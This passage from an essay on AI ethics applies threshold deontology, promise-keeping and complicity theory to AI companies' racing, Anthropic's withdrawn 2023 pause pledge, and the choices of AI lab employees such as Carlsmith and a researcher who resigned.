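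Threshold deontology could permit a launch that would otherwise be wrong. Suppose an asteroid will certainly kill everyone next year, and only a superintelligence could work out how to deflect it. If building one carried a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, a developer should surely be allowed to try. Nagel's ratio of fifty lives saved for each person killed, applied mechanically, would forbid it. A 3 percent risk amounts to 246 million expected killings, so the launch would have to save 12.3 billion lives, more than the world's population. The ratio gives the wrong answer here because Nagel meant it for killing one person to save others, whereas this launch improves everyone's chances.

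Instead of an asteroid, developers cite disease, other threats to civilisation and the danger that somebody worse will build the system first. Disease is the weakest of these as a case for crossing a threshold, because its victims die at a steady rate whether or not anyone hurries, and developers can still wait for a safer system. According to Alexander, Moore's threshold is also easier to reach by averting horrible consequences than by making people quite well off. A child's death from malaria is plainly horrible, but it is less clear that missing the chance to live to 1,400 makes dying at 95 horrible in the relevant sense.

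The same theory could permit forbidden ways of stopping a developer. Suppose a saboteur believes that blowing up a data centre would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million but kill one night watchman. On average he would save 8,200 people, well over Nagel's fifty. If expected lives saved can justify killing, then almost anyone who can claim a tiny effect on the risk of extinction may kill, and the constraint disappears. Developers could use the same argument to justify testing a dangerous system on people who had refused to take part.

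To avoid this, a threshold deontologist has to require more than a high expected number of lives saved. Nagel requires that the killing be the only way to prevent the evil, and elsewhere he says that the reasons for breaking an absolute rule must be "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". The saboteur meets neither condition, since the company could rebuild, its rivals would continue, and he could have campaigned for a law instead. The developer without an asteroid also meets neither, since it can't be nearly certain that its launch would prevent a greater catastrophe or that nothing safer would.

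The threshold is lower for lesser wrongs. An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement to reveal a serious danger needs a much weaker justification than the saboteur. A government that stops a dangerous launch by law may not have to meet the threshold, for the same reason that the policeman may stop the surgeon even when no catastrophe is at stake.

Anyone who accepts a threshold must therefore apply the same standard of proof to both sides. A critic of AI who thinks a likely catastrophe is enough to justify violence must also allow a developer to break the rules to prevent a catastrophe that the developer sincerely thinks is just as likely. And if a developer may risk eight billion lives because something worse would probably happen otherwise, a saboteur who believes the developer's warnings may risk the watchman's life.

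## Building because others will: Anthropic and its pledge to pause

When developers say that something worse would happen if they stopped, they usually mean that a careless rival would build the same thing. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has had to explain ever since why people who fear advanced AI are building it. In its constitution for its AI model Claude, Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less. In 2023 Anthropic also argued that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, and admitted that building those models for research might speed up the development of dangerous technology.

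The bet relies on the factual claim that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race than without it. Even if that is true, a deontologist will ask whether it entitles Anthropic to take a risk that would otherwise be wrong.

### Has Anthropic slowed the race or sped it up?

Anthropic's defenders can point to its early restraint and its influence on other companies. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a public race, but kept it for research. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own, and that such policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

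Critics answer that Anthropic now helps set the pace of AI development. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat rival models on most common tests. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, acknowledges some evidence that early investors understood the company to have committed to staying behind the frontier. He also thinks Anthropic's researchers have done a fair amount to speed up AI, including through Amodei's work on early GPT models before the company existed.

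Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025, so he isn't neutral, but he concedes a good deal to the critics. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, because it can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, set an example and argue for regulation. He distrusts any version of this argument that requires Anthropic to do these things even when they would badly damage its business. The AI industry seems worse to him without Anthropic, but he warns that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and some of them might be making other companies safer.

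The best-documented evidence of Anthropic's influence on other companies is their similar safety policies, though a company can copy a safety policy without slowing down. Anthropic pushed the frontier with Claude 3 Opus, but the release doesn't show how fast the frontier would have moved without Anthropic. Anthropic has quite possibly made other companies both more careful and more hurried, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

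### Why not minimise the violations?

A constraint against endangering people does not require anyone to minimize the total amount of endangerment, even if Anthropic is right that a rival would otherwise take a greater risk. Similarly, you may not kill one person to stop someone else from killing two, and the sheriff may not hang an innocent man to stop a mob.

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler argued that it is hard to defend a constraint against killing one innocent person to prevent more such killings. If these killings are so terrible, it seems rational to want fewer of them, yet the constraint forbids the act that would lead to the fewest. Nozick's reply that each person has only one life doesn't remove the difficulty, because the people you fail to save also have only one life each.

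One answer is that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. Frances Kamm showed that this answer is incomplete. In one example, a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people. He regrets it, but he can now stop the explosion only by killing a bystander. If he cared only about minimizing his own killings, he should kill the bystander. Most of us think he may not. The constraint protects the bystander from him and has little to do with keeping him free of guilt.

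Kamm explains the constraint by the status of the people it protects. If morality allowed killing one person to prevent five murders, others could permissibly kill any of us when doing so would prevent enough murders. Because morality forbids this, we are to some degree inviolable. This is true even of the five who are murdered, since their murderer had no right to kill them. Shelly Kagan objected that the same rule makes us less worth saving, because it stops others from doing whatever it takes to rescue us. It isn't obvious whether being inviolable or being more worth saving is the higher status.

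A simpler reply is that respecting people differs from producing as much respect as possible. If you promise to come to a friend's wedding, you owe it to her to be there, and you may not skip it even if your absence would persuade two strangers to keep similar promises to their own friends. Scheffler could answer that this describes the constraint without justifying it. But the example does show that constraints are no stranger than promises, which few people find paradoxical.

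If this is right, a developer can't justify its own recklessness just by showing that it will prevent more recklessness by others.

### Endangering people in order to protect them

The usual examples involve sacrificing one person to save others. A developer that joins the AI race endangers the same people it claims to protect, which makes its case much stronger.

In a famous 1973 example by Bernard Williams, Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon a captain who is about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen of them go if Jim shoots one. The villagers beg Jim to accept. Williams disliked how quickly a utilitarian would reach an answer, but he thought Jim should probably shoot. The man Jim kills would have died anyway, so he loses very little by Jim's choice, and the others are saved.

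Everyone put at risk by an act can gain from it if it replaces a greater risk. Suppose a gunman is about to fire at Bob with a six-chamber revolver that holds three bullets. He will leave if you fire at Bob instead, with a six-chamber revolver that holds only one. Your shot would cut Bob's chance of dying from one in two to one in six. If you have no other way to stop the gunman and no time to ask Bob, it is hard to see how firing would wrong him. You could truthfully tell him that you did what was best for him, as Frick's government could tell the families of the vaccinated children.

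But small changes to the story make it wrong to fire. If the gunman will still fire after you do, Bob's chance of dying rises to 7 in 12, or 58 percent. If Bob shouts that he would rather you called the police, you should call them. And if the gunman drew his revolver only because he saw you reaching for yours, you are partly to blame for the danger you say you are reducing.

The same doubts apply to AI. Let r be the risk of extinction if a rival builds superintelligence without competition from a more careful company. If the careful company joins, it has a chance q of finishing first, and its own system carries a risk a. Competition may also make the rival hurry, so call the rival's new risk r′. If only the first system matters, joining reduces the total risk when

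q × a + (1 − q) × r′ < r

Suppose the rival's risk is 20 percent without competition and the careful company's is 10 percent. If the careful company has an even chance of finishing first, joining helps unless it drives the rival's risk above 30 percent. If its chance is only one in five, joining does harm once the rival's risk exceeds 22.5 percent. So a careful company that is unlikely to win can make everyone less safe by speeding up its rivals only a little.

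The assumption that only the first system matters also favors the careful company. If both companies build superintelligence and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent, so the careful company has added eight points to the rival's 20 percent. To avoid adding risk, its system would have to stop the rival's from being dangerous, perhaps by helping to defend against it. Anthropic's published plans rely mostly on research, setting an example and advocacy, which may make a rival safer but can't force it to stop building.

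A deontologist could reasonably permit joining if it lowered the risk to each person and there was no safer way to lower it. The people at risk could still complain that nobody asked them, and many might prefer that governments stop both companies, as Bob would prefer that the police step in. If the careful company's system did kill everyone, that company would have killed them, and it would be no less guilty because another company might have done the same.

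Carlsmith accepts much of this. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, medical and economic benefits don't justify developing superintelligence at the present level of understanding, and the only viable justification is that somebody else may develop it otherwise. He would prefer an enforced agreement that nobody builds it until people know far more about doing so safely, but he doesn't think Anthropic should therefore shut down alone.

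### What if every company reasoned this way?

Under Kant's universal-law formula, you may act on a principle only if you could want everyone to act on it. Anthropic's principle might be stated as "build dangerous AI if others will build it anyway and you would be more careful." Christine Korsgaard has argued that a principle fails Kant's test if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on it, as with falsely promising to repay a loan.

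Anthropic's principle is meant to put careful developers in the lead. If every company that thought itself careful joined the race, none would have much of a lead, and each new entrant would give the next one a reason to join. Something like this has already happened, since OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI.

A defender could say that the fault lies with companies that overrate their own caution. If every company applied the principle honestly and knew how careful the others were, the least careful company would have no worse rival to forestall, so it would have to stop. The next least careful would then have to stop for the same reason, and so on until nobody was building. The principle therefore allows a race only if some company ignores it or misjudges how careful it is compared with the others, as at least four of five companies would if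 each believed it was the most careful.

What should a careful company do if others do ignore the principle? Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, discusses Kant's claim that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. She writes that Kant's theory seems to "leave us powerless in the face of evil". She argues that the lie passes the universal-law test, because the murderer thinks you don't know his purpose and so would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. But the lie does violate the humanity formula, because he can't consent to being deceived.

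She proposes a two-level theory. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* explains that in her theory the universal-law formula always applies, but the humanity formula and Kant's related ideal of a community whose members treat one another as ends may sometimes be set aside in dealing with evil. The paper argues, against her, that the universal-law formula forbids the lie too.

Even if Korsgaard is right, her theory is only of limited help to a developer. She relaxes the duties you owe to the murderer because of what he is doing. That may let you lie to him, but it doesn't justify endangering the neighbors by burning down the street to keep him from reaching your friend. A developer that races a reckless rival similarly endangers billions of people who have done nothing wrong.

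The developer could adopt a narrower principle of building only if a reckless rival will go ahead whatever anyone does and its own building lowers the risk to everyone. Everybody could act on that principle without defeating its purpose, so it seems to pass the test. The developer would still have to show that both conditions are true, and the revolver example suggests that the second could easily fail. Korsgaard also thinks that the ideal should still guide people who have to depart from it. A company that races because it sees no alternative should therefore be working to create one, for instance by pressing governments for rules that would bind both it and its rivals.

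### Rivals who will not stop

Some decision theorists reach a rule like Kant's by a different argument. If the police question identical twins in separate cells, each twin knows that the other will reason as he does. If he decides to betray his brother, his brother will almost certainly betray him, so he should choose as if he were choosing for both. By the same reasoning, an AI company should stop if it would want every company in its position to stop.

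Carlsmith doesn't think this shows that Anthropic should stop. The beliefs and intentions of some companies in the race, and of some that might join it, suggest that they would build anyway, whatever anyone else did. They aren't like the second twin, because their decisions don't follow Anthropic's. A policy that Anthropic chooses for everyone who reasons as it does won't cover them.

This is a good reply to the argument about the twins, but it applies only to rivals who will never stop. Other companies may share enough of Anthropic's fears to reach the same decision. If those companies stopped together, the rest might slow down, because followers learn a great deal from the leaders' models and methods. How much this would help depends on how capable the remaining companies are on their own.

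The reply also doesn't answer Kant, whose argument doesn't depend on what other people will actually do. For Kant, a false promise is wrong even if nobody else lies. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race regardless of what its rivals do, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so. In 2023 Anthropic had tried to settle part of that question in advance.

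### What Anthropic pledged in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic 2023), published on 19 September, sorted AI models into safety levels loosely modelled on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, then the company's best model, at level 2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would either make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

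Each level required stronger safeguards, some before training and others before release. Anthropic committed to pausing development of more capable models, or delaying their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. It would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. If a test gave such a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

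In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, likewise describes the first version as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards.

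Anthropic kept an important part of this pledge when it introduced the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, although it wasn't sure that its models had become dangerous enough to need them. It also loosened some details. In 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it decided that the level 3 safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, explaining that the dangers in question didn't depend much on theft by the few employees capable of it.

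### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that, before building the most capable systems, developers make a strong argument that these systems won't cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic now says of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so whether it promises to delay depends on its competitors.

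| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead, and clearly no competitor will soon catch up | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that would be no harder for Anthropic to adopt | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |
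| A close race against a careless competitor | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in Anthropic's own list, but it follows from the others. It also describes the situation Anthropic seems most worried about. Anthropic kept the appendix containing these commitments when it revised the policy again in July 2026.

In place of the old pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports once the models become capable enough.

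Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Even an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models could help people with dangerous biology gave ambiguous results, and newer models had come out by the time it finished. The American government had begun to favour competitiveness over safety rules. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models. Anthropic cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research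 institute, that calls protecting a model from the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

### Was the pledge a promise?

A promise gives somebody else a claim on what you do. If you tell a friend that you plan to come to dinner and then stay at home, you have only changed your plans, but if you promised to come, you need her permission or a very good excuse to stay at home.

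In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said that it was making a "public commitment", but in the same sentence it said that the framework would evolve. It also allowed its board to change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it had set up to help keep the company to its mission. Thomas Hobbes argued that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. If Anthropic could likewise drop its pledge at any time, perhaps it never made a promise.

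A right to make changes usually has limits, though. If a lease lets a landlord revise the house rules, he can't use that clause to rent your room to someone else. Anthropic wrote that it expected most changes to be incremental. It described only one situation that might justify a substantial loosening, an extreme emergency in which, for example, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. The pledge was a promise that Anthropic could amend, which is more than a statement of plans. A reasonable reader in 2023 would have concluded that ordinary competition did not justify loosening it substantially.

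It is harder to say who received the promise. T. M. Scanlon thinks that breaking a promise is wrong mainly because you have led someone to rely on an assurance that you knew they wanted. On that view, Anthropic owed most to people who acted on the policy, such as employees who took jobs there because of it. It also owed something to the British government, which it had addressed directly. Most of the people whom AI endangers have never heard of the policy, so Anthropic gave them no assurance. They are like children whose dying father was promised by a friend that he would look after them. The friend made the promise to the father, but the children will suffer most if he breaks it.

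Only the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. Anthropic's board and trust are part of its own governance, so their approval can't release it from the pledge. The government could have released Anthropic from whatever it owed the government, and each employee could have released it from whatever it owed that employee. Nobody could have done this for the public except perhaps its elected representatives, and Anthropic doesn't say it asked them.

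### Did the pledge depend on rivals?

Some promises have unstated conditions. If you promise to meet a friend for a picnic, you don't have to sit in the park during a thunderstorm. Perhaps everybody understood that Anthropic would pause only if its rivals were reasonably careful too.

In a footnote to the 2023 text, however, Anthropic explained that a model's safety level should not drop because other companies had released dangerous models. To avoid a "race to the bottom," it held that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes the earlier policy as applying whether or not other developers did the same.

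In October 2024, Anthropic added a warning to its policy that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Employees who joined after that had notice of the condition. But you can't add a condition to a promise after someone has relied on it, so the warning did not change what Anthropic owed to people who had joined earlier.

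Competition is also hard to treat as an unforeseen change like the thunderstorm. Companies were already racing in 2023, and Anthropic made the pledge to say what it would do in a race, so the race is hard to accept as an excuse for breaking it.

The difficulty of the safeguards is a poor excuse too. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not provide them, and it can pause. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and one company may be unable to keep a determined state from stealing its models, but the pledge was most useful when the safeguards were out of reach.

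### Could Anthropic justify withdrawing it?

The best defence of breaking the pledge is that keeping it would harm the people it was meant to protect. Suppose you promise a neighbour to keep her gate locked so that her children can't run into the road. If her house catches fire, you should open the gate without waiting to ask her, because keeping it locked would defeat the purpose of the promise. Anthropic could make the same argument if a pause would really leave advanced AI to more reckless developers.

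People disagree about whether a pause by Anthropic would make the world less safe. Critics think it might make the world safer, because if such a valuable company stopped for fear of killing everyone, governments and its rivals' employees would be forced to take the danger seriously. Defenders answer that as long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous, most people would think Anthropic was deluded, and its competitors would take its customers. Neither side can prove its prediction. Anthropic also profits from believing that it should continue, which is a reason to want someone else to make the judgement.

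Supporters of the change also argue that it lets staff report risks more candidly, because the people who test a model are under great pressure to find it safe if finding it dangerous would halt the business. This argument has some merit, but banks have a similar problem when their own staff value risky loans, and the usual remedy is to bring in an outside auditor and keep the rules on losses. Anthropic's plan for external reviews is a step in that direction, though the company could have introduced them without dropping the pledge.

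Anthropic deserves credit for withdrawing the pledge openly and early. It published its reasons, and it says it had not yet reached a point where a careful company would have to pause while others raced ahead. If you promise to lend a friend your car in June, it is better to back out in April than on the day. But she still had a claim to the car, and early notice mainly helps if she can find another. Employees who disliked the change could leave, but the public had no other company to rely on for the same promise.

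Discussing the early investors, Carlsmith says he thinks a company that sincerely holds back and later finds stronger reasons to go ahead has not broken a promise, even if it gained from its reputation for restraint. That may excuse Anthropic's move to the frontier, if it never promised the investors otherwise. It less easily excuses Anthropic for revising its pledge to pause, which was a written commitment. Carlsmith, writing before version 3.0, thought that even properly approved revisions showed how little anyone can rely on voluntary policies as competition intensifies.

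For Kant, keeping a promise is a perfect duty, and a principle of keeping safety promises only until competition makes them hard to keep would fail the universal-law test for the same reason as the borrower's false promise. For W. D. Ross, a weightier duty could override the promise, so the answer would depend on whether continuing actually protects people. Ross also thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise still owes the other person amends. Anthropic's risk reports might be part of those amends, since they give the public new information.

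### Similar clauses at other companies

Other developers' safeguards, like Anthropic's, depend partly on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its framework that year, Google DeepMind wrote that its decision to adopt the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

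OpenAI made the opposite kind of promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A likely trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. If every company had made and kept such a promise, the most careful one could have slowed down without fear of being overtaken. But each company would have had to admit that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, and people who founded a company out of distrust are unlikely to admit that.

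The newer clauses require less of each company and so achieve less. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wait for good evidence that the others are careful, they might all become careful together, or they might equally all keep racing, each correctly pointing out that the others haven't stopped. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have shown it.

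## Taking a job at an AI company: when does helping make one complicit?

The people who run an AI company decide which risks to take, but they need a large staff to train the models, test them and keep the accounts. Someone considering one of those jobs may doubt that competition justifies the company's choices but still hope to do some good there. If the company wrongs the people it endangers, does she wrong them too by helping?

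Joe Carlsmith faced this question in 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied the risks of AI for about seven years, to join Anthropic. He took the job even though he put the risk of catastrophe in double digits and wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction. He added that "everyone who chooses to work there should face this fact directly".

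### Carlsmith's reasons

Anthropic hired him to help write Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. He raises the objection that improving such a document may achieve little, because if AI destroys us, it will probably do so by disobeying one. He answers that an obedient model could still do terrible things if its instructions were badly written, and that the document also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

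Carlsmith believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but his decision to work there doesn't depend on that belief. He thinks he could work for a harmful company if his own work there did good. Joining a harmful company normally does harm, because an employee normally strengthens whatever her employer is doing. But she may instead reduce the harm, as a safety inspector might at a careless mining company.

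He recognizes that this argument is consequentialist. In a footnote he writes that there remains a "further question whether it's deontologically permissible" to do such work, which he declines to settle in detail. Intuitively, though, he feels fairly sure that some people he knows at AI companies are acting rightly, among them Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic. If he is right about them, showing that a company does net harm isn't enough to show that nobody should work there.

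I think this modest conclusion is correct. A doctor who treats the inmates of a brutal prison isn't doing wrong. But the intuition is about particular people and doesn't explain what makes their work permissible, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether hers is. Carlsmith was also about to join the people he was judging, which is another reason to want an argument in addition to the intuition.

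One reader replied that Carlsmith's post reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he had ignored the obvious alternative of opposing the company, perhaps by campaigning for a treaty. The second charge is a little unfair, because Carlsmith does discuss efforts to restrain AI companies. He answers that the world also needs AI safety research, and that people inside a company can share evidence of danger and support regulation. But he doesn't explain why this job was better than his own alternatives, which is what the reader most wanted to know.

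He took precautions. He is free to write publicly about AI without Anthropic's approval, except about his own work there, and he plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He published his doubts partly because he worried that his joining would lead people to trust the company too much.

### Two people who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British scientists working on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In a 1985 essay quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he wrote that the idea of using his knowledge to make such a weapon was "abhorrent" to him. But he convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *leaving manhatten project* (2005), he says he never envisaged using it, even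 against the Germans.

*Rotblat Account*, a longer extract from the essay, describes how this reason ceased to apply. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The introduction to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

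Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he wondered why they stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no scruples and left it to other people to decide how to use their work.

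His departure did nothing to stop the bomb. Security officers had wrongly suspected him of planning to take its secrets to the Soviets, and although their case collapsed, they forbade him to tell anyone at Los Alamos why he was leaving. His official excuse was worry about his wife in Poland, so he could not have hoped to persuade his colleagues by leaving. He left because he no longer had a good enough reason to help. He later moved into medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*. Forty years later, he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently in the same situation.

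Jacob Coxon left much more publicly. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the posts. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but feel they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will do it responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and thought that anyone who rushes aligning a superintelligence should first be extraordinarily confident there is no better course.

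In an interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that the race would force it to cut corners. He had found its safety efforts earnest, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Queally in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. But he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

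Coxon gave two kinds of reason for leaving. At first he thought "I can't be part of this anymore", and only later decided that a public resignation might be useful, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Someone could hold the first reason even if leaving changed nothing, as when Rotblat left, but the second depends on what leaving achieves, and by November Coxon was unsure about that. He told an audience at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Ten days later he told AFP that there was not enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

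That month he also called a slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors an important factor in his decision to leave. The slide shows training efficiency rising ever faster, but its vertical axis has no numbers, as Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) points out. His posts in September are better evidence of his reasons.

The bigger difference between the two men is that Rotblat's rival had stopped and Coxon's had not. Rotblat joined to counter a German bomb, so he had no reason to stay once there wasn't one. If an enforceable treaty stopped every other company from building superintelligence, the argument that somebody else will build it anyway would no longer hold, and an employee who had relied on it would be in Rotblat's position. Anyone who joins for this reason would do well to write down in advance what would make her leave, since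 curiosity and her career will still be reasons to stay.

### What makes help complicit?

To be complicit, a person has to contribute to somebody else's wrong. If Anthropic does nothing wrong by building its models, its staff can't be complicit in building them. But if it does wrong the people it endangers, its employees might share the blame, for several reasons that philosophers have suggested.

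One way to be complicit in a harm is to cause some of it, but this doesn't seem to be necessary. Christopher Kutz's example in *Complicity* (2000) is the bombing of Dresden, which involved so many Allied aircraft, more than a thousand, that the city would have burned even if any one of them had not flown. If each airman were accountable only for the difference he made, nobody would be accountable for the bombing. Kutz concludes that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally play their part in it, whether or not their part made a difference.

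Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributes, whether she knows what she is contributing to, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They also think a person can be right to help even if helping makes her complicit. After the Rwandan genocide, aid workers fed refugees in camps that the killers partly controlled. The food helped the killers, but without it many innocent people would have gone hungry.

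Some people excuse taking such a job by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. In the same essay as Jim and the twenty villagers, Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist in poor health with small children. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian would tell George to take it. Williams objected that George would then have to set aside the convictions central to his life whenever other people's plans made that useful.

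A deontologist may also care about the people the weapons would kill. If George slowed the research, those people would have little to complain about, much as Bob has little to complain about if you fire at him with the safer revolver. But George can slow the research only by doing his job badly, which his employer would presumably notice, and if he does it well, he is helping to make the weapons.

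Replaceability is a weaker excuse than it sounds, even if we only count deaths. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, and its 1,000 engineers contribute equally to that risk. The expected toll is 820 million deaths, or 820,000 per engineer. An engineer who could be replaced by someone 95 percent as good might say that she answers only for the other 5 percent, but that is still 41,000 deaths. If all 1,000 engineers reason this way, together they answer for 41 million deaths, and nobody answers for the remaining 779 million.

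### An engineer, a safety researcher and an accountant

How these tests apply depends on the job. All three people in the table work for a company that, by assumption, is wrong to take the risk.

| | Capabilities engineer | Safety researcher | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Makes the models more powerful | May make them safer, but may also make them easier to sell | Keeps the company running |
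| Knowledge | Usually knows the warnings well | Studies the danger for a living | May know only what is in the news |
| Shared purpose | Aims at more capable models | Aims at safe ones, and may oppose the race | Aims to keep accurate books |
| If she refuses the job | Someone nearly as good may take it | Someone less careful may take it | Someone just as good will take it |

The engineer's job is the hardest to defend. She usually knows that her employers think the technology might kill everyone, and her work is meant to make it more powerful. She can say that her company is more careful than its rivals and that she is helping it stay ahead. One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities has given roughly this defence, while putting the chance that the work is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at about 25 percent. But this defence holds only if every step of the company's argument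 is true, including the claim that its presence doesn't make its rivals hurry.

The safety researcher is in a better position than George because she helps the people at risk by doing her job well. She can also want the company to slow down without working against her own project. Hubinger stayed after publicly agreeing with Coxon and believes Anthropic "is trying its best", according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*.

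But safety work isn't always harmless. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and companies then used it to turn erratic text generators into popular chatbots. Carlsmith thinks some people have been too fastidious about such side effects, though he sees arguments on both sides. A researcher can't foresee every use of her work, but she can ask whether it would still be worth doing if the company used it to develop AI faster. A test that detects deception probably would be, while a technique that mainly makes the model more pleasant to use might not.

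The accountant is harder to place. On Kutz's view, she bears some responsibility for the company's project because she takes part in it. A bookkeeper who knowingly does the accounts for a gang is complicit even if she never sees a gun. But an AI company also helps people write letters and find errors in software, and much of the accountant's work serves those purposes. On Lepora and Goodin's approach, she would be much less complicit than the engineer because she adds little to the danger. She would be more complicit if she arranged the loans for a huge new training run that she knew the safety staff had opposed.

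By these tests, Coxon and Carlsmith could both have been right, because Coxon's work made models more capable, while Carlsmith's is meant to make them behave better. In November, Coxon doubted whether he had been right not to stay and do safety research, but he did not question his decision to stop working on pretraining.

He also kept his OpenAI shares. He called them "blood money" at Stanford, and a few days later he promised to give their value to AI safety organisations. He had already given up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before he would have owned any. Holding shares adds much less to the danger than training models does, but it means profiting from the conduct he condemns.

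### Scott Alexander's search for a rule

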